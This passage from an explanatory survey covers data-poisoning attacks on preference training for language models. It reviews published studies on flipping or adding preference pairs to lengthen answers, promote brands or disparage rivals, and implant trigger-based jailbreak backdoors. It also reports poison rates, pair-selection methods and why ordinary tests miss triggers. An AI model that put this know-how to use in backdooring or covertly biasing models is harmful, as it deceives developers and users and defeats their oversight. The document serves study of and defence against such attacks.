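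In the other experiments, RankPoison's harm to safety ranged from nothing measurable to a large rise in harmful answers. On the larger LLaMA-13B, harmful answers rose from 4.71% to 5.37%, and on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF they fell slightly, from 20.75% to 20.42%. In a version that tied the flips to a trigger, harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.49% to 14.26%. The figures have no margins of error, so the smallest changes may be chance. In all of these tests, RankPoison harmed safety less than flipping labels at random did.

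A developer might still miss the poisoning, because it did not appear to make the chatbot less helpful overall. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the poisoned chatbot more helpful than the clean one on 17.78% of the test questions, less helpful on 11.61% and equally helpful on the rest.

The attack required flipping many labels. A poison rate of 1% failed to lengthen the answers, and Wang and colleagues put the minimum at 3%, which would be around 10,000 labels in a dataset of this size. Nearly every pair contains some evidence about length, so the attacker cannot concentrate the flips on a small topic. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could read the entire dataset, which is more plausible for a platform or an intruder than for an annotator.

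Other habits may be easier to implant. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, their frequency in the chatbot's answers rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. Perhaps the clean data contained few comparisons that taught the model anything about exclamation marks, so little counteracted the flipped labels.

### Promoting or demoting a single answer

An attacker who cares about one particular answer may need far fewer flips. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the RankPoison paper, studies attackers who want a reward model to score a chosen target higher or lower than everything else. One example is a firm that wants a competitor's product to look worse. The attacker knows the dataset and can flip a limited number of labels, but can't change the options that people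 compared.

Wu and colleagues chose hard targets. In promotion attacks, they targeted the option that a clean reward model scored lowest, and in demotion attacks, the one it scored highest. The success rate for promotion is the share of other options that the target equals or beats after the attack.

The researchers tested two ways of choosing which labels to flip. One estimates mathematically how each flip would change the trained model. The other looks for pairs in which the losing option resembles the target and makes that option the winner. The second, simpler method often worked as well as the first, and it worked better on product reviews when the reward model was a neural network. It was also the only one they could run on a language model, because the calculations for the first grow too large.

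The table gives approximate results for the best promotion attack in each setting.

| What the reward model scored | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of a simulated one-legged robot | 10% | 90% |
| Movements of two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Play in Atari video games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Amazon product reviews, neural reward model | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon product reviews, neural reward model | 5% | 100% |
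| Amazon product reviews, linear reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers scored for safety, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |

The attacks had little effect on the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Wu and colleagues discuss random flips in the robot simulations, where such flips did little to promote the target.

The last row is the most alarming result. It comes from a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. Demotion also succeeded completely at that rate. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset, which draws on a limited set of prompts and answers and so contains many that are identical or very similar. When many of the relevant pairs are near copies of each other, 90 flips can reverse much of the evidence about one answer. A more varied dataset might be harder to attack. Wu and colleagues also ran this experiment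 only once, because the data were limited, and ran the others five times.

The 100% describes a reward model's scores, since Wu and colleagues did not go on to train a chatbot with that model. PPO rewards only answers that the chatbot generates, so a very high score for a bad answer has no effect unless the chatbot produces something like it. The penalty for drift makes such an answer even less likely. This helps to reconcile the result with RankPoison's minimum of 3%, on the same base model and a larger version of the same dataset. Wu and colleagues only had to change the rank of one answer, rather than a chatbot's habits across all prompts as Wang and colleagues did.

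### What one flip does in DPO

These experiments show that the choice of pairs matters but give no general rule for how many flips an attacker needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives one for a simplified form of DPO. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts. In the simplified form, each answer to a prompt is described by a fixed list of numbers, called features and written ψ. Training adjusts only the weight of each feature, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. Training a real chatbot also changes the features.

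If this model currently predicts that 80% of people prefer A, a label for A pulls it towards A with a strength of 0.20 and a flipped label pulls it towards B with a strength of 0.80, just as in a reward model. The total change is 1.00. If the model had predicted 99%, the two pulls would be 0.01 and 0.99, and the total change would again be 1.00. In symbols, flipping a pair changes the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the training step, by

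β(ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻))

The model's current weights don't appear in this expression, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

Each flip is like an arrow of fixed length and direction. If the model were at the attacker's target, the honest data would pull it away with a total force g, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose arrows add up to cancel g. This gives the same answer as the vote count for the topic with 800 labels for A and 200 for B. At a tie, each label pulls with a strength of one half, so the honest data pull towards A with a net strength of 400 − 100, or 300. Each flip reduces that by one, so 300 flips produce a tie and the 301st gives B the majority.

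Because real pairs differ from one another, the problem of finding the smallest set of arrows that cancels g is too hard to solve exactly for large datasets. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods and limits that no method can beat. If no answer's features are longer than 1, no arrow can be longer than 2β, so the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) flips, where |g| is the size of the force. A small β weakens each flip, but it also weakens the pull of the honest labels, so it doesn't necessarily protect the developer.

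A second limit depends on how similar the pairs are. A hundred arrows of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are at right angles to one another. The attack can't hit its target if g is longer than any sum the attacker's flips could reach. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of why a dataset full of similar answers was so easy to poison.

Yang and colleagues ran small tests on pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, using a fixed language model to turn the answers into features. In one test they selected seven of 50 pairs at random, worked out what target flipping those pairs would produce, and then tried to recover the flips from the target. Both of their methods found all seven. After retraining, the model's choices were about 19 times further from the clean model's than from the target's. In a larger test with 401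 pairs and ten flips, the faster method found more of the right pairs when the pairs were dissimilar. Similar pairs make a powerful attack possible, but they also make the original flips harder to identify.

Yang and colleagues tested only models that do not generate text, and they built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. An attacker who starts with a goal, such as recommending a particular medicine, may find that no set of flips achieves it. In some runs, the retrained model ended up nearly as close to the target even when the method had chosen many of the wrong pairs, so ending up close to the target is weak evidence that the choice of pairs mattered.

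When a neural network learns its own features, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so the formula holds only at one point in training and can't guarantee where the model will end up. Yang and colleagues show that the formula also applies to a reward model with fixed features, but they don't show what the chatbot would do after PPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), an October follow-up mainly about a defence, goes somewhat further. It uses three public preference datasets and includes preliminary tests on small models without the simplified structure.

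### Changing verdicts as they arrive

When a learner keeps collecting new comparisons, its earlier mistakes affect which ones it collects next, which gives the attacker another advantage. Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, exploit this in an attack on live feedback, in which the attacker intercepts verdicts before they reach the learner.

The simulation uses an 11-by-11 grid. At each step the learner can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Moving right earns the highest reward on average, 0.8, and moving down the lowest, 0.2. The learner isn't given these rewards, only how often a simulated annotator prefers a move to a fixed reference move, which is moving down from the centre. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest annotator prefers moving right to the reference 65% of the time, and moving down 50% of the time.

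The attacker wants the learner to move down everywhere. The attacker leaves verdicts on moving down unchanged, but replaces the verdict on any other move with a random one, drawn as if that move had a reward of zero. Such a move beats the reference only 45% of the time, so moving down looks like the best choice.

At first the learner tries every move, so the attacker has to interfere often. As the learner starts to favour moving down, it tries the other moves less, and the attacker leaves a growing share of the comparisons alone. In the simulation, which Yang and colleagues ran five times, the learner ended up mostly moving down, and the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of moves. The learner also stops asking about moves whose value it can already work out from earlier comparisons, which helps Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many verdicts the attacker must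 change.

The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether each behaviour fits the target and knows how much reward the reference earns. The target must prescribe one definite action in each situation, and the reference must either fit the target or have a true reward of zero. People's choices must follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry, and the learner must be able to request the same comparison many times. With the grid simulation's settings, the theory requires about 28 billion verdicts on each new move, ignoring a constant factor. A simulated annotator can supply that many but people can't, so the proof gives little idea of how many verdicts an attacker would have to change in a real chatbot's training. Yang and colleagues also propose a defence for cases where the attacker can alter only a limited number of verdicts on each behaviour.

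The result also depends on how much people like the target. The attack makes every other behaviour look worthless but doesn't make the target look better. If people saw no value in the target, every behaviour would look equally worthless, and the learner would have no reason to choose the target. Yang and colleagues derive their limit on how far the learner can stray from the target by considering a target with the highest possible reward, so the guarantee should be weaker for an unpopular one. Such an attack would probably work better for an answer that people find acceptable, such as one that mentions a certain brand, than for dangerous advice that nearly every annotator rejects.

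## Adding comparisons that promote or disparage a target

Flipping a label can only promote an answer already in the dataset. If no answer mentions a certain soft drink, flipping labels is unlikely to teach a chatbot to recommend it. An attacker who adds comparisons also writes the answers in them, so this is the obvious method for a company that wants a chatbot to praise its product or disparage a rival's.

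Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this attack on a full training process, from SFT through a reward model to best-of-N. They chose six targets: Coca-Cola, Shell, Pfizer, the American reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood, refugees, and the anti-fascist movement Antifa. For each target, one attack tried to make a chatbot mention it favourably and another unfavourably. They ran both on two public datasets, for 24 attacks in all. The datasets were Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with about 349,000 pairs derived from Reddit votes, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with about 44,000 pairs.

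### The added pairs

To promote Coca-Cola, for example, a language model rewrote replies that people had preferred to include praise for the drink, whatever the conversation was about. At least half of the added pairs marked a reply with this praise as better than the one people had rejected. Other pairs marked it as better than a similar reply that criticised Coca-Cola. The rest marked the rejected reply as better than the critical one, which taught the reward model to rank criticism of the drink below even a poor answer. The disparagement attacks reversed the roles of praise and criticism.

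Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to SHP (a poison rate of 1.0%) and 2,000 to HH-RLHF (4.6%). Because developers often reuse preferred replies as examples for SFT, the researchers also added the poisoned replies to the SFT data, at rates of 5.1% for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF.

The pairs that included the opposite tone were essential for controlling the tone. Without them, the reward model learned to reward the target's name almost regardless of what the reply said about it. On HH-RLHF, more than 99% of the time, it scored replies that mentioned the target in the wrong tone above the replies people had preferred. A company that left out these pairs while trying to disparage a rival could end up promoting that rival.

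### Three rounds of amplification

The reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, a Google model from 2022. Poisoning left its accuracy on ordinary test pairs almost unchanged, at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on SHP. But it made the model much more likely to score a poisoned reply above the reply people had preferred, a comparison that the training data did not contain. On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model scored the poisoned reply higher in 31% of cases when the reply praised the target and 14% when it disparaged the target. After poisoning, these figures were 95% and 80%. On SHP, they rose from 62% and 67% to 91% and 89%.

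The chatbot, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, then went through three rounds of best-of-N training, with N = 32. If 5% of its replies mention the target and the reward model always scores those highest, 81% of the replies the chatbot next trains on will mention the target (1 − 0.95³²).

Growth was slower in practice, because the reward model sometimes scored another reply higher and the chatbot did not copy its training data exactly. Favourable mentions of refugees still rose quickly on HH-RLHF, from 3.1% of replies after SFT to 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% over the three rounds.

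The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the target in the intended tone, first after SFT and then after the third round.

| Target | HH-RLHF, praise | HH-RLHF, disparagement | SHP, praise | SHP, disparagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 9.2 → 100.0 | 1.9 → 55.7 | 24.4 → 99.7 | 13.3 → 38.9 |
| Coca-Cola | 7.9 → 99.9 | 0.8 → 11.2 | 3.2 → 6.1 | 3.8 → 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 11.6 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 29.8 → 99.5 | 9.7 → 18.4 |
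| Planned Parenthood | 12.1 → 99.5 | 2.4 → 75.2 | 18.9 → 96.3 | 2.7 → 1.2 |
| Refugees | 3.1 → 99.7 | 0.3 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 33.9 | 3.0 → 16.4 |
| Shell | 13.9 → 99.9 | 1.5 → 52.2 | 31.1 → 93.4 | 5.3 → 3.0 |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if this share tended to rise and ended at 10% or more. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, and nine reached at least 95%. The researchers used another language model, Google's PaLM 2, to classify the tone of the replies. Its labels matched their own on 90% of 480 sampled replies, but on only 80% of those from the disparagement attacks on HH-RLHF, so that column is the least certain.

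### What this means for a competitor

Praise attacks succeeded in 11 of 12 cases, but disparagement attacks succeeded in only seven. The difference appeared as early as SFT. The SFT data for each disparagement attack contained as many disparaging replies as the data for the matching praise attack contained praising ones. Yet on HH-RLHF, the chatbot praised the target in 9.6% of its replies on average and disparaged it in 1.3%.

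Honest labels may partly explain this on HH-RLHF, where the clean reward model penalised gratuitous insults much more than gratuitous praise. They don't explain it on SHP, where the clean model scored disparaging replies slightly higher than praising ones. Whatever the cause, a company would probably find it easier to promote itself than to disparage a rival.

Attacks generally succeeded only when the reward model was strongly biased. In 17 of the 18 successes, the reward model scored the poisoned reply above the one people had preferred at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was the disparagement of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, which appeared in 11.2% of replies even though the reward model favoured the poisoned reply only 71.4% of the time. A high threshold makes sense with best-of-N, because a reply that mentions the target has to outscore up to 31 others, not just one.

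A biased reward model did not guarantee success, because best-of-N can only select from replies the chatbot already produces. In the attack promoting Coca-Cola on SHP, the reward model scored 94%, but the share of the chatbot's replies praising Coca-Cola rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%. Every attack with a starting rate above 5.3% succeeded, as did six with lower starting rates.

These starting rates already reflected the attack, since the chatbot had been trained on the poisoned replies in SFT. An attacker who could poison only the reward model's data would have to rely on the chatbot mentioning the target without being trained to. An attacker who could poison only the SFT data would be hindered by a clean reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to rank the poisoned chatbot's replies, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the chatbot's replies did. This suggests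 keeping the two sets of data separate as a defence.

The strongest attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in 99.9% of its replies will do so even in a conversation about wrinkles, and a developer would see this within a few questions. A competitor would want a weaker effect, or one limited to questions about drinks. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that more targeted pairs might limit the effect to one topic, but they didn't test this.

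An attacker would find it difficult to aim for a weaker effect. The same number of pairs in the same dataset produced rates from 0.6% to 100%, depending on the target and the tone. The result also depends on the number of training rounds, which an outside attacker does not choose. Refugees appeared in nearly all of the replies after three rounds, but would have appeared in 20% after one.

Promoting a target might also benefit its rivals. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target's name in the poisoned replies with that of a similar organisation or group and scored the replies again. After the attack that promoted Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored praise for Pepsi above the reply people had preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 97% for praise of Coca-Cola. After the attack that promoted Shell, the figures were 68% for BP and 95% for Shell. After the attack that disparaged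 Coca-Cola on SHP, the reward model rewarded disparagement of Pepsi as often as disparagement of Coca-Cola. These results cover only reward scores. SFT had exposed the chatbot to the target's name but not the rival's, so the chatbot might rarely have produced replies that benefited the rival.

### The attack on 22 models

All 24 attacks used the same 11-billion-parameter chatbot. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark first released in 2024. For their content-injection test, they altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF (about 4,800) by rewriting the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Unlike Baumgärtner and colleagues, they added a trigger to the prompts in those pairs, left the SFT data clean and trained with DPO. They measured success as the increase, over a clean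 model, in the share of answers that mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Yi-1.5-9B to 82 on Qwen-1.5-14B. It exceeded 50 points on five models and stayed below 10 on six. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the targets about as often as clean models did.

Results also varied widely between targets on the same model. On Llama-3-8B, the attack added 86 points for Trump but only 6 for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how often a clean model mentions the target. That fits Llama-3-8B fairly well, since its clean version mentioned Trump 36 times in 8,552 answers and Tesla five times. But it does not fit Qwen-2.5-7B, whose clean version mentioned Trump 25 times and Starbucks never, yet the attack added 2 points for Trump and 78 for Starbucks.

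Poisoning the SFT data had a much stronger and more consistent effect. On the three models that Fu and colleagues tested this way, the average increase was between 86 and 97 points. For one of them, Phi-2, the increase was less than 4 points when only the preference data was poisoned. This suggests that much of the success on FLAN-T5 came from the poisoned replies in SFT.

The mentions were mostly favourable or neutral, although nobody had asked for praise. On Qwen-1.5-14B, a classifier rated 56% of the answers that mentioned Tesla as positive and 9% as negative. The attacks also made this model's answers less helpful. GPT-4o-mini judged the clean version's answers more helpful than the dataset's original preferred answers in 58% of 100 comparisons. This share fell to 41% with the Tesla attack and 26% with the Trump attack. Phi-2, on which the attack barely worked, did not show this decline.

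In their second test, alignment deterioration, Fu and colleagues tried to reduce one quality of the answers at a time. They chose about 3,100 pairs, 5% of UltraFeedback, in which one answer was clearly better on that quality, then flipped the labels and again added a trigger. A separate reward model scored the results. Helpfulness fell most, with Llama-3.1-8B dropping from 64 points to about 6. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points across the 22 models, and honesty by less than 12. A company that wanted to damage a rival's chatbot might therefore find it easier to reduce the helpfulness of its answers than their truthfulness.

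### The effect of the poison rate

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate in the content-injection test from 0.01% to 5% on three models. They found that the logarithm of f, the share of answers that mention the target, rises in a straight line with the poison rate r:

log f = a·r + b

For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, with r written as a fraction, so that 1% is 0.01. The formula gives these shares:

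| Poison rate | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 78% |

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about four. Under Fu and colleagues' formula, a poisoning rate of 0.1% has almost no effect and most of the change comes after the rate has passed 3%, so a developer who tested a small contamination could badly underestimate the effect of a larger one. The formula is at odds with their conclusion that "even a minimal amount of poisoned data" can substantially change a model's behaviour.

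The formula is only a rough guide. For Trump on Llama-3-8B at a poison rate of 3%, it predicts that 189% of answers will mention him, which is impossible; the measured figure was 86%. The growth in mentions cannot stay exponential and must flatten as it approaches 100%. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B at the same poison rate, the formula predicts about 6%, but the main test found 65%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison on the reward model alone. When they cut the pairs added to SHP from 3,500 to 2,000, the reward model scored the poisoned reply above the preferred one in 79% of comparisons, down from 90% and below the level that most successful attacks needed. Halving the pairs added to HH-RLHF barely changed this rate, but it made the reward model much worse at telling disparagement from praise. The clean dataset stayed the same size in each test, so the results don't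 show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data caused these effects.

### Larger models were not reliably safer

The table shows results averaged over the four targets or the four qualities for the model families that Fu and colleagues tested at several sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Content injection, increase in points | Alignment deterioration, loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
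| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 billion | 36.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 14 billion | 81.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 9.7 | 13.1 |
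| OLMo | 7 billion | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 10.6 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 billion | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 billion | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Content injection became more effective as models got larger in some model families and less effective in others. Fu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to factors such as pretraining data, architecture and training method, but did not test these separately. Vulnerability also varied with the trigger, and the success of the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers.

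Alignment deterioration looks more consistent, since the larger models in every family lost more points, but they also started with higher scores. In Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the attack removed 75% to 82% of the clean model's helpfulness score, with no clear trend by size.

Using a smaller reward model did not reliably protect against the poisoning either. Baumgärtner and colleagues repeated the reward model training with a smaller version of FLAN-T5. On HH-RLHF, the smaller model was less susceptible than the larger one to the disparaging pairs but nearly as susceptible to the promotional ones. On SHP, it was about as susceptible to both.

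### Results on newer models

Experiments from 2026 test newer models, but each repeats only part of the original attack. A side test by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, has the most similar aim. They tried to make models speak negatively about AI whenever a user raised the subject. The models first went through clean SFT, then DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. The share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% on Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023, but only to 7% on the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

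Both models had nevertheless learned to rank nearly all the poisoned answers above the alternatives. This can happen because DPO's loss depends on the relative probability of two answers. If training halves the probability of the poisoned answer and cuts that of its alternative to a hundredth of its previous value, the loss falls, but the chatbot becomes less likely to write either. A high preference for poisoned answers is therefore weak evidence that an attack will show in conversation. Similarly, a biased reward model was not enough for the attack to work on FLAN-T5.

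A bias can also grow without any false labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a chatbot whose good answers tended to contain a chosen word and whose poor answers did not. Judges who picked the better answers therefore tended to pick ones containing the word, and the reward model learned to reward it. Increasing N from 1 to 16 in best-of-N raised the word's frequency from 20% to 60%. Best-of-N also led to more promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. When the answers with and without the word were equally good, the bias did not grow.

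In those tests the bias began in the chatbot, but Hahm and colleagues also used the resulting preference data to train reward models for clean chatbots. PPO then raised the word's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% on Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with a rise to 100% in the chatbot with the built-in bias. The data alone therefore had a modest effect. This suggests that a contributor who writes answers could make a chatbot mention a brand more often by attaching its name to better answers, which honest annotators would then prefer.

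More training does not always strengthen an implanted preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that labels can pass on a liking for an animal, such as cats or lions. The effect grew when the researchers repeated SFT but was weaker overall after a second round of DPO. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. On two of three tasks, the attack was already strong after the second pass through the data and stayed at that level through the fifth.

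The preference pairs may not need to mention the trait they teach. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which models acquired a chosen trait, such as sycophancy (the habit of flattering users), from DPO on selected pairs that seemed unrelated to it. The effect also appeared in models other than the one used to select the pairs. An attacker might promote a brand this way, although the experiments concerned general behaviour, not products.

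Ordinary preference training can also change which brands a chatbot recommends. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models typically named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open models with published training stages, DPO shifted choices towards the recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet a search of the relevant requests among 260,000 preference pairs used for one of these models found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand first. Parikh suspects that the shift came from the brand preferences of the AI judges that rated the answers. If a chatbot begins to recommend a rival's product after preference training, its developer therefore cannot conclude that someone poisoned the data, and searching the data for the brand's name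 might not reveal the cause.

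## Hidden triggers, and what survives later training

Ordinary test questions don't reveal a backdoor, because they lack the attacker's trigger. Whether the backdoor reaches the finished chatbot depends on the training method and on the data the developer uses in later training.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people on new pairs of answers. The prompts for those pairs almost never contain the trigger, since only the attacker knows it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how little such a test reveals. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 42,537 pairs in which annotators chose the less harmful of two answers. In some pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They wanted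 a chatbot that would comply with any harmful request containing the trigger and behave safely otherwise.

The table shows how often a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B scored the less harmful answer higher on about 2,200 test pairs, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Poison rate | Approximate poisoned pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
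| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Every poisoned reward model did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary pairs. The differences are probably due to chance, but a developer who used that test to choose among these models would have picked a poisoned one.

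So few pairs are enough because honest annotators provide no evidence about the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to outnumber them. The attack only has to overcome what the reward model has learned from prompts without the trigger and applies to prompts with it. The choice of trigger made little difference to the reward model, and the attack worked with all seven triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried.

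Harmful requests in the data wouldn't reveal the attack either. Harmlessness data is supposed to contain them, because annotators have to compare different answers to each one.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr's best-known finding is that poisoning 0.5% of the data can corrupt a reward model, but the corruption is incomplete at that rate. The clean model's accuracy was 73%, so a model that reversed all of its choices would have an accuracy of about 27%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell about two-thirds of the way from 73% to 27%. With 5% poisoned, it fell nearly all the way.

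They then used PPO to tune LLaMA-2 chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A clean reward model scored the chatbots' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only once the attacker poisoned about 5% of the pairs, and it was stronger at 10%. The average score on prompts without the trigger did not fall.

PPO needs more poison partly because it can reinforce only the harmful answers that the chatbot already produces. Suppose a chatbot complies with 1% of harmful requests and PPO samples one answer to each prompt. With 212 triggered prompts, the chatbot would produce about two harmful answers, and with 2,127 about 21. A higher poison rate also strengthens the reward model's mistaken preference for harmful answers, so each of them receives a larger reward.

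This assumes that the developer reuses the prompts from the preference data in PPO, including those with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr call the assumption crucial. Some developers get their prompts elsewhere; Meta, for example, draws them from recent user traffic. PPO might then never train the chatbot on a prompt with the trigger.

The 5% threshold also depends on the attacker's aim and the length of training. A poison rate of 3% was enough when PPO went through the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with one pass. The same rate was enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

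PPO made the attack harder but also made a successful backdoor more general. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, Rando and Tramèr's chatbots extended the behaviour to unfamiliar requests after PPO, but not after SFT alone.

### DPO and the choice of pairs

DPO might seem easier to poison because it has no separate reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), using the same 42,537 pairs on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough under DPO, while PPO required at least 4%.

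The 0.5% figure comes from an attack that selects which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a chatbot with DPO on clean data, then calculated the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, as in the DPO loss, for each pair. They added the trigger to the pairs with the largest gaps and swapped their labels. In these pairs the clean chatbot most strongly favours the answer humans chose, so a swapped label contradicts it most.

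GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings after five passes through the data.

| Poison rate | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen by implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the pairs were chosen at random, poisoning 0.5% of them had no measurable effect. An attack on DPO then required 4% to 5%, about as much as Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO. The tenfold difference between the methods therefore applies only if the attacker can select the pairs. Rando and Tramèr had also tried poisoning the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness, but this changed the reward model about as much as poisoning random pairs did. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of PPO training make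 it harder for an attacker to benefit from selecting pairs.

Even for that attacker, 0.5% may be optimistic. After two passes of training, the selected pairs raised the harm rating to only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs. Rando and Tramèr's main PPO experiments used a single pass. A clean reward model, which gave stronger attacks higher scores, also rated the 0.5% attack below the random 4% attack, at 2.46 against 3.02. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran no PPO experiments, so the comparison with PPO relies on two papers that used different models and settings.

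Few people could make this selection. The attacker needs the dataset and a model similar to the target's starting model to train on, because the best pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2's top pairs hardly overlapped with either model's. As with RankPoison, a training platform or an intruder could carry out the attack more easily than an annotator.

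The trigger matters more than the selection of pairs, since randomly chosen pairs with a trigger worked better than even carefully selected flips without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that an attacker without a trigger may have to poison as much as 25% of the data to make a chatbot generally harmful, which they call impractical. They also found that a lower β, which permits more drift, made the chatbot more vulnerable.

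Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They proved that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. Their attacker adds new pairs, without a trigger, until training produces a chosen target behaviour. Apart from rounding, the number of pairs the attacker must add under DPO is at least

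(λ/0.28) · (d − √ε)² − n

where d is the distance between the weights of the target and the starting model, ε is how far the result may miss the target, n is the number of honest pairs, and λ is the strength of an extra penalty on changing the weights. They compare this minimum with a number of pairs that would be enough under RLHF.

DPO has the advantage because the attacker's added pairs must move the chatbot's own weights the whole distance d. Under RLHF, the pairs only have to teach the reward model a preference, and PPO then moves the chatbot's weights. If both methods use the same features to represent answers, the reward model's weights need to be only β times as large as the change in the chatbot's weights, or a tenth as large at β = 0.1.

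The result has little bearing on real chatbots, however. The usual DPO loss has no λ term, and when λ is zero the minimum is negative, so it sets no limit on the attacker. The minimum also subtracts n, because every honest pair might happen to help the attacker. With λ = 1 and the 42,537 pairs used above, d would have to exceed about 109 before the formula required any added pairs. Nika and colleagues argue that targets usually lie far from the starting model. They also assume that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct whatever pairs the attack needs. None of this contradicts the work of Pathmanathan and colleagues, who swapped labels on real text and used a trigger.

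### Poison in more than one stage

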